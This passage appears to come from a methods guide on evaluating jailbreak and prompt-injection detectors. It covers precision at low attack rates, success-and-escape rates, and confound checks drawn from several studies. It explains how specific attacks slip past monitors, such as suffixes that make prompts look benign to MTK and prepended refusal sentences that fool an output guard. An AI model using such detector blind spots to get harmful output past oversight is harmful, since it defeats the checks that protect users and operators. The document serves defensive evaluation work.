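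The intervals above also treat the threshold as fixed. To include its uncertainty, the evaluator can use the bootstrap, which means resampling both the calibration and the attacked responses with replacement, resetting the threshold and recomputing the rates. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each rate gives its interval. For a clustered family like SAA on Llama-2, this interval could be far wider than the Wilson interval.

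### How many alarms are real attacks

Detection rates and FPRs do not show how often an alarm is right. That share, the precision, also depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of all responses is attacked,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and one response in 1,000 is attacked. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are attacked and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign responses. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged responses are attacked, a precision of about 8%. A reviewer would read about 12 flagged responses for every attack found.

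*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the same collapse for two classifiers trained to detect prompt injections. The table sets them beside the worked example.

| Share attacked | TPR 90%, FPR 1% | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 89% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 7% | 4% |

When attacks are rare, precision is roughly π × TPR/FPR. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% therefore raises precision very little, while cutting the FPR to a tenth multiplies it several times. With one attack in 1,000, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, precision is 47%. Piet and colleagues report results at 0.1% FPR for this reason. Their retrained detector caught nearly all the jailbreaks in their dataset at that rate, but about half of its alarms would still be false with one attack in 1,000.

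Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs is of little use to an operator. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 0.94 for MTK on GCG at 5% FPR on such a set. With the same TPR and FPR, precision would be about 0.02 if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack.

Operators seldom know the attack share precisely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in calls and similar interactions, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of shares, and reporting it separately for cases where the share differs, for example by the kind of action requested. It also notes that checking only high-stakes moments raises the attack share among the cases checked, and therefore raises precision.

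The constructed detector has an FPR of 1.55%. With one attack in 1,000, its precision is 3.7% if the attacks are split equally among the three families, 5.8% if they are all role-play, and 0.4% if they are all translations.

### Attacks that both succeed and escape

An operator may care most about attacks that work on the model and also get past the detector. The evaluator can count these responses directly and divide by the number of attacked responses. The same figure is

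success-and-escape rate = success rate × (1 − TPR among successful attacks)

Zhang and colleagues define a measure of this kind but multiply the success rate by the miss rate for all attacks. They describe the product as the joint probability that an attack succeeds and escapes detection, which is correct only if detection does not depend on whether the attack succeeds.

When a detector's chance of missing an attack depends on whether the attack succeeded, the success rate and the overall miss rate give only a range for the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection. That share can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, with attacks optimized to evade MTK, 38% of attacks succeeded and MTK missed 48%. The product is 18%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 38%. Their statement that at most 19% of attacks both succeeded and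 escaped in any of these tests therefore assumes that misses don't depend on success, which they did not check. The product is exact where a detector missed every attack, as several did on Vicuna.

Piet and colleagues published enough data to compare the two calculations. They tested active monitoring, which acts only when a response is harmful, and their retrained prompt classifier against two machine-optimized attacks. The last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

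| Attack, detector | Success rate | TPR, successful | TPR, all | Succeed and escape | Product with overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, active monitoring | 74% | 79% | 59% | 16% | 30% |
| AutoDAN, active monitoring | 77% | 51% | 40% | 38% | 46% |
| GCG, prompt classifier | 74% | 14% | 12% | 64% | 65% |
| AutoDAN, prompt classifier | 77% | 10% | 9% | 69% | 70% |

The product is nearly twice the true figure for active monitoring on GCG, but it is almost right for the prompt classifier because that detector flags successful and failed attacks at nearly the same rate.

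Multiplying the overall miss rate by the attack success rate can instead underestimate the success-and-escape rate when a detector catches failed attacks more easily than successful ones, as PIShield did with injected instructions. In the constructed example, suppose 100 of the 250 persuasion attacks succeeded and the detector missed 45 of those. The success-and-escape rate is 45/250, or 18%, but multiplying the overall persuasion miss rate of 24% by the success rate of 40% gives 9.6%.

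Suppose 30 of the translation attacks succeeded and the detector missed all 30, a success-and-escape rate of 12%. The detector is far worse at catching translation attacks, but persuasion attacks do more damage because they succeed more often against this model.

Attackers' efforts to escape detection can also affect whether their attacks succeed. Biswas found that rewriting injections to evade a detector made them less effective, which gave the detectors a small, accidental protection. Measuring success on the original attacks and escape on the rewritten ones would therefore overestimate the danger. There were only 13 injections per category, and Biswas treats only the total over all 91 attacks as robust.

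*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a judge's false positives inflate the reported success rate. A judge that breaks the decision into smaller parts did well in the paper's comparison, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on two datasets. If 10% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that finds all of them and has a false positive rate of 5.8% will report a success rate of about 15%.

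### The results table

The table below completes the constructed example. Its AUROCs, its results at a 5% target and the two role-play attacks that succeeded and escaped detection are also invented. A caption should name the model, the detector and its stage, the scoring length (here 128 output tokens), the source and size of the calibration set, and the number of distinct requests in each family. If the detector uses reference examples, the table should also give the range of each rate over several redraws of those examples. Precision belongs on a separate line with the assumed attack shares, because it depends on how common attacks are in a service as well as on the detector.

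| Group | Responses | AUROC | Flagged, 1% target (95% interval) | Flagged, 5% target | Succeeded and escaped (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,000 | – | 1.55% (1.1–2.2%) | 5.3% | – |
| Role-play | 250 | 0.99 | 96% (92.8–97.8%) | 98% | 0.8% (0.2–2.9%) |
| Persuasion | 250 | 0.95 | 76% (70.3–80.9%) | 85% | 18% (13.7–23.2%) |
| Translation | 250 | 0.93 | 6% (3.7–9.7%) | 41% | 12% (8.5–16.6%) |

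## Testing whether the score responds to the attack

A detector can get good results without responding to attacks at all. In an invented example, a detector counts apology phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 128 tokens of each response. The model refuses 200 of 250 attacks and 20 of 2,000 ordinary requests, and every refusal contains an apology. The detector then has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, even with every response cut to the same length and the threshold set correctly. If attackers find a jailbreak that always works, the detection rate falls to 0%.

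Refusal wording remains a confound after the evaluator equalizes length, and topic, prompt template and dataset style can be confounds too. Attacked and benign inputs often come from different collections, so any formatting or phrasing that identifies the collection also predicts the label.

The table lists five checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | Extra work | Result if the score tracks the attack | Sign of failure |
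|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with simple baselines | Scoring existing texts | The detector adds to what the baselines can separate | A baseline does as well, and the detector adds nothing to it |
| Keep the prompt, change the response | Rescoring, some new texts | The score changes with the response | The same alarms whatever the response |
| Keep the request, remove the attack | New responses | Fewer alarms without the attack | As many alarms, or more |
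| Change the language | Translation, new responses, a new threshold | Similar detection in each language | Detection collapses where the attack still works |
| Leave out a source or attack family | Retraining for each one left out | A small drop on the part left out | A large drop |

Retraining comes last because it takes a lot of compute for a large classifier. Retraining a linear probe takes minutes, so the evaluator can do it right after the baselines.

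### Simple baselines

A perplexity baseline scores each response by the average perplexity of its first L tokens. The evaluator should compute the AUROC separately for each attack family. On three of the four models that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt despite performing poorly on average, so a new detector that does the same might be responding only to unreadable text.

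The result may be quite different for outputs. A prompt with a strange suffix can still produce a fluent answer, so we can't infer the perplexity of the response from the perplexity of the prompt.

Another baseline is a classifier that counts words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared such a classifier with probes trained on a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probes distinguished harmful from benign prompts with an accuracy above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which used only the counts of words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. This shows that vocabulary alone was enough to solve the task, though it doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary.

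In a fixed-length test, the evaluator can train a word-count classifier on each of these texts, using separate training data:

- The full prompt. This classifier should do well, because the prompt contains the attack. If an output-stage detector adds nothing to it, there is little reason to wait for L output tokens.
- The request without its jailbreak wrapper. An AUROC near 1 means that the topics or phrasing of the requests already separate the groups. Matched benign prompts should bring it down.
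- The first L tokens of the response. This shows how well a detector could do by recognizing typical words in the answers.

A detector and a baseline can have the same AUROC without using the same signal. To check whether they do, the evaluator can bin the responses by baseline value and compute the detector's AUROC within each bin, as with the length-only baseline. If it falls to about 0.5, the baseline accounts for the detector's result.

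To test whether a detector responds to refusal wording, the evaluator needs only a list of refusal phrases. The evaluator uses the list to divide the attacked and benign outputs into refusals and answers, then compares the alarm rates. In the apology example, the detector flags every benign refusal and misses every successful attack, which shows that it responds to refusal wording rather than to the attack. The benign group needs enough refusals for this comparison, and hard benign prompts are a good source of them.

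### Keeping the prompt and changing the response

Many output-stage detectors receive the prompt as context, so they can base their score on the prompt and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues found that their output guard, HaloGuard 2.0, had largely learned to do this in its first phase of training.

They trace the problem to common training data, in which nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token because a model that complies usually starts answering at once. In their own corpus, only 3,122 of 144,721 unsafe responses (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm. A guard trained on such data is penalized very little for flagging a response at the first token, before the text shows whether it is harmful.

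Early harm is only part of the explanation, since the prompt must also predict whether the answer will be harmful. It did so imperfectly in this corpus, where at least 119,338 of the 264,059 responses to harmful requests were safe. A guard that flagged every response to a harmful request would have wrongly flagged at least 36% of all safe responses in the corpus. A test set without refusals or safe answers to harmful requests could not reveal this error.

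To expose the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guard from the first training phase gave these results:

| Alarm on | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe response only (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both responses | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither response | 134 | 40.4% |
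| The safe response only | 0 | 0% |

The guard gave both responses the same verdict in 86% of pairs. On the unsafe responses, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harmful text began, so the guard could only have been responding to the prompt or to harmless introductory text. The same guard had an average F1 score of 72.8% on six public benchmarks, which alone would not have revealed the problem.

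Lenin and colleagues also take the zero in the last row as a sign that the guard was judging the prompt. This part of the argument is weak, because a perfect guard would never flag only the safe response either. If the responses had no influence, the 46 pairs with different verdicts should have split about evenly between the two directions. All 46 went the right way, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 70 trillion, so the guard was using the response, but far too little.

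The pairs can also contain a confound. In an early attempt to fix the guard, different models wrote the safe and unsafe responses in the new training data. The share of correct pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 score on the six benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to writing style, which the guard could use to tell the two models apart. In a later version of the data, the same model wrote both responses in each pair.

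A detector can also use topic as a shortcut. In another experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

The released model's weights are the average of those of the original guard and a version trained on the corrected pairs. In an earlier round of this work, the averaged model detected 47.6% of the responses that turned harmful partway through, while the corrected version alone detected 72.6%. The averaged model had a better F1 score on the benchmarks, 81.0% compared with 76.3%. Choosing a model by its benchmark score can therefore bring back part of the shortcut.

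An even easier version of this check replaces every response with the same harmless paragraph, cut to L tokens, and keeps the original prompts. Any remaining separation between the attacked and benign groups comes from the prompts. If the AUROC hardly changes, the detector is in effect a prompt-stage detector. It may still be useful, but its detection rate is not evidence that the output carries a signal. A detector that reads only the response text must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here, because all its inputs are identical.

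The evaluator can also add a refusal sentence to the start of each harmful response and cut the text at L again. The score should barely change if L is large enough to keep the harmful part. An earlier HaloGuard model failed this check, and attackers could evade the model by adding such a sentence.

### Keeping the request and removing the attack

To find out whether the attack itself affects the score, the evaluator runs the same requests with and without it. If the score responds to the attack, removing the attack should lower the alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for MTK, using their 850 distinct requests and the SAA suffixes. They kept the threshold at the value set for a 5% FPR on real user prompts.

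| Model | Detected with suffix | Detected without suffix | AUROC with suffix | AUROC without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.2% | 93.5% | 0.940 | 0.979 |
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 96.9% | 0.851 | 0.986 |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% | 0.745 | 0.781 |

MTK fails the check on all four models. On Llama-2, it flagged at least 700 of the 850 requests only when the suffix was absent. On Mistral, it flagged 99.9% of requests with the suffix and almost as many without it, so the harmful request alone was enough to trigger it.

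How MTK computes its score helps explain the Llama-2 result. For each of the ten stored benign examples nearest to the prompt, MTK counts the stored harmful examples that are nearer to the prompt than that benign example. Its rank value r is the average of these ten counts plus 5.5, and MTK checks for unusual values of r.

Plain harmful requests presumably have many harmful examples nearby and therefore an unusually high r. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, Tehabsim and colleagues found that prompts with the SAA suffix had fewer harmful examples ahead of their benign neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did. As an invented example, suppose the average count is 4 for a typical benign prompt, 300 for a harmful request and 1 for the same request with the suffix. The values of r are then 9.5, 305.5 and 6.5. The suffix can hide the request because it brings r close to the benign value. Since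 r can't fall below 5.5, a prompt that looks "too benign" can score only slightly lower than a typical benign one.

The score therefore measured how far a prompt departed from the usual pattern of benign prompts. Harmful requests departed strongly, and adding the suffix reduced the departure. The attacked prompts still departed slightly, so the AUROC could stay at 0.94 on Llama-2.

A complete version of the check also puts benign requests through the same attack. This gives four groups:

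| | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign request | Group A | Group B |
| Harmful request | Group C | Group D |

If the score tracks the attack, it is higher in B than in A and higher in D than in C. If it tracks harmful topics, it is high in C and D and low in A and B. Another control is to wrap the requests in a harmless template of similar length, such as an ordinary role-play. If this raises the score as much as the jailbreak does, the detector is responding to the presence of a template.

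Each request serves as its own control, so only the requests whose verdict changes carry information. If b requests raise an alarm only with the attack and c only without it, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With b = 60 and c = 20, z is about 4.5, far more than chance would usually produce. A negative z means the attack suppresses alarms, as it did for MTK on Llama-2. If an attack has very few distinct requests, the result is less certain than this formula suggests.

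For output-stage detectors, removing the attack often turns an answer into a refusal, so the score may respond to the refusal. The evaluator should also compare scores within the pairs where the model refused both times or complied both times. This leaves fewer pairs, but it removes the largest difference between the responses.

The reverse experiment keeps the phrasing of a harmful request and removes the harm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts this way, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. A probe that detects harm should flag neither the rewrites nor the paraphrases. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged when trained with Alpaca as the benign data.

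| Model | AdvBench, harmless rewrite | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, harmless rewrite | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes were reacting largely to how the prompts were phrased. Some rewrites may also have been odd enough to raise the score, as "make a bread" suggests, and paraphrasing would have removed the oddness along with the phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which people wrote to sound dangerous, so vocabulary must matter too.

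These results are all from the prompt stage. The corresponding check for outputs is to rewrite a harmful answer as a harmless one with the same layout, for example by turning a numbered procedure for a crime into a recipe.

### Changing the language

A detector may unintentionally depend on particular words. The diffusion-model detector in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* uses the initial ratio of refusal to compliance probabilities as one signal, and this ratio depends on two lists of English tokens. On Chinese prompts, the model gives these tokens little probability and the ratio no longer works well. Its performance recovers with newly derived Chinese lists.

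This suggests that the lists caused much of the failure. A model can be about to refuse in Chinese while assigning almost no probability to "sorry" and "cannot". To confirm this, the evaluator should record how often the model refuses in each language. If refusals remain common but detection drops sharply, the detector is missing refusals that still occur. If refusals disappear as well, the model's safety training may have failed in that language.

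Word choice matters even within English. In the same paper, five well-chosen tokens gave an AUROC of 0.95, while lists of synonyms that missed the model's usual words lowered it to 0.80. A practical fix is to build the lists automatically. The researchers ranked tokens by their average probability on held-out harmful and benign prompts and kept the top ten for each group. These lists came within 0.05 AUROC of the handwritten ones on the LLaDA models and outperformed them on Dream-7B.

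Language also affects detectors that read outputs. Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 1,709 conversations, each available in 17 languages and labeled by whether the response was harmful.

| Language | Harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 92.5% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 88.0% | 10.0% |
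| Hindi | 77.8% | 12.8% |

For Hindi, a new threshold would not close the gap. Raising it until the FPR matched the 4.7% in English could only lower the detection rate below 77.8%. If both rates had moved in the same direction, a shift in the scores might have fully explained the gap, and recalibration might have closed it.

To run this check, the evaluator translates attacked and benign prompts, generates new responses, and sets a separate threshold on benign responses in each language. A speaker of the language should read a sample of the translations, because a poor translation can stop an attack from working. The same L may also cover less text in Hindi or Thai than in English, because many models split Hindi and Thai words into more tokens. Repeating the check at a larger L shows whether this affects the results.

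Testing a translation-based attack family requires benign prompts in the same language. If every Zulu prompt in a test is an attack and nearly all benign prompts are in English, a detector can catch the whole family by recognizing Zulu. Its detection rate alone cannot rule this out.

### Leaving out a data source

A trained detector can learn to recognize the collections in its training data. To test for this, the evaluator retrains the detector without one collection, then tests it on that collection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for linear probes that read a model's activations at the end of the prompt. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, two of which Fomin merged for this test.

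With ordinary cross-validation, where every collection contributes to both training and test data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When each collection was left out in turn, it fell to 0.912. The drop was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. The next table shows the accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B for the six collections with an official test set.

| Collection | Share of malicious prompts | Accuracy, collection in training | Accuracy, collection left out |
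|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron contains only harmless emails, so the probe's accuracy on it is 100% minus the false positive rate (FPR). Leaving Enron out of the training data raised this FPR from 0.8% to 17.4%. Cross-validation would not have shown the increase, because the probe would have been trained on other Enron emails.

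Eleven of the 17 collections contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so for those eleven, recognizing the collection is enough to know the label. A classifier trained to identify the collection from the model's activations was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. This shows that a detector could have recognized the collection instead of the attack, but the collections also contain different attacks and topics, so some of their differences are legitimate signals.

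Removing the shortcut proved difficult. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the collections. Detection rose by 21.4 points on one collection of email injections but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Disabling 14 suspicious features from the sparse autoencoder changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap.

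Part of the measured drop may be due to differences in thresholds and score scales. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the accuracies all use a fixed threshold of 0.5, although the best threshold varied widely between probes. An evaluator can avoid both problems by holding out one attack source and one benign source together. The evaluator then retrains the detector, sets its threshold on the remaining benign data, and measures AUROC, detection rate and realized FPR on the two held-out sources.

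Wang and colleagues found a much larger drop with less varied training data. They trained each probe on Alpaca and one collection of harmful prompts, then tested it on three other collections. The probes' accuracies on these collections convert directly into detection rates and FPRs.

| Model | Harmful training data | FPR on Dolly | Detection on HarmBench | Detection on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
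| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

All four probes were at least 99.4% accurate on data like their training data. On new data, the Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful prompts. A plausible reason is that it learned to separate questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly instructions, so harmful instructions would have looked benign.

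Neither study tested outputs. The problem could easily carry over, because a collection's typical phrasing and format influence the answers a model gives.

If a detector requires no training, the evaluator can instead leave a source out of the calibration data used to set its threshold, or out of any reference examples it stores.

### Leaving out an attack family

Leaving out an attack family tests whether a detector can recognize a method it hasn't seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. With one attack family left out at a time, AdvGuard detected 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

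AdvGuard uses only the user's queries. It gives each query a risk score and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough. When a group of linked queries has an unusually high total similarity, a neural network evaluates the pattern of links. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same demand produces a large, tightly linked group.

The study's four attack families use paraphrasing, optimization, a trained attacking agent and random mutation, but all pursue the same goal. Leaving one family out of the training data therefore removes a method but keeps the topic. The benign queries in the main experiment included mathematics problems, film reviews and general questions, which rarely concern system prompts. A detector that recognized the topic, or just the repetition, could pass this test without learning anything about the attacks' methods.

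One experiment provides some evidence against a purely topical explanation. The risk score for single queries caught only 69% of attacks, while adding up similarities across queries raised detection to 100%. However, this suggests that repetition drives detection, and all the families may share it. The summing step also needs no training on attacks, so leaving a family out would hardly affect it. A strict test has to exclude the family from the training data of both the neural network and the classifier that scores single queries.

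Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard on benign conversations with natural follow-up questions, and its false positive rate was between 1.34% and 3.42%. This is better evidence that the detector tolerates ordinary repetition, but the attacked and benign conversations still mostly differ in topic.

A harder test would use benign sessions that share both properties with the attacks. For example, a developer might ask a model ten times to reword the system prompt of a new application, or a student might ask a series of questions about how prompt leakage works. The held-out attack family should also pursue a different goal, such as getting the model to write malware over several turns. AdvGuard was designed only for system prompts, so it could reasonably fail on the new goal, but the result would show how much of the 99.98% depends on the four families' shared topic.
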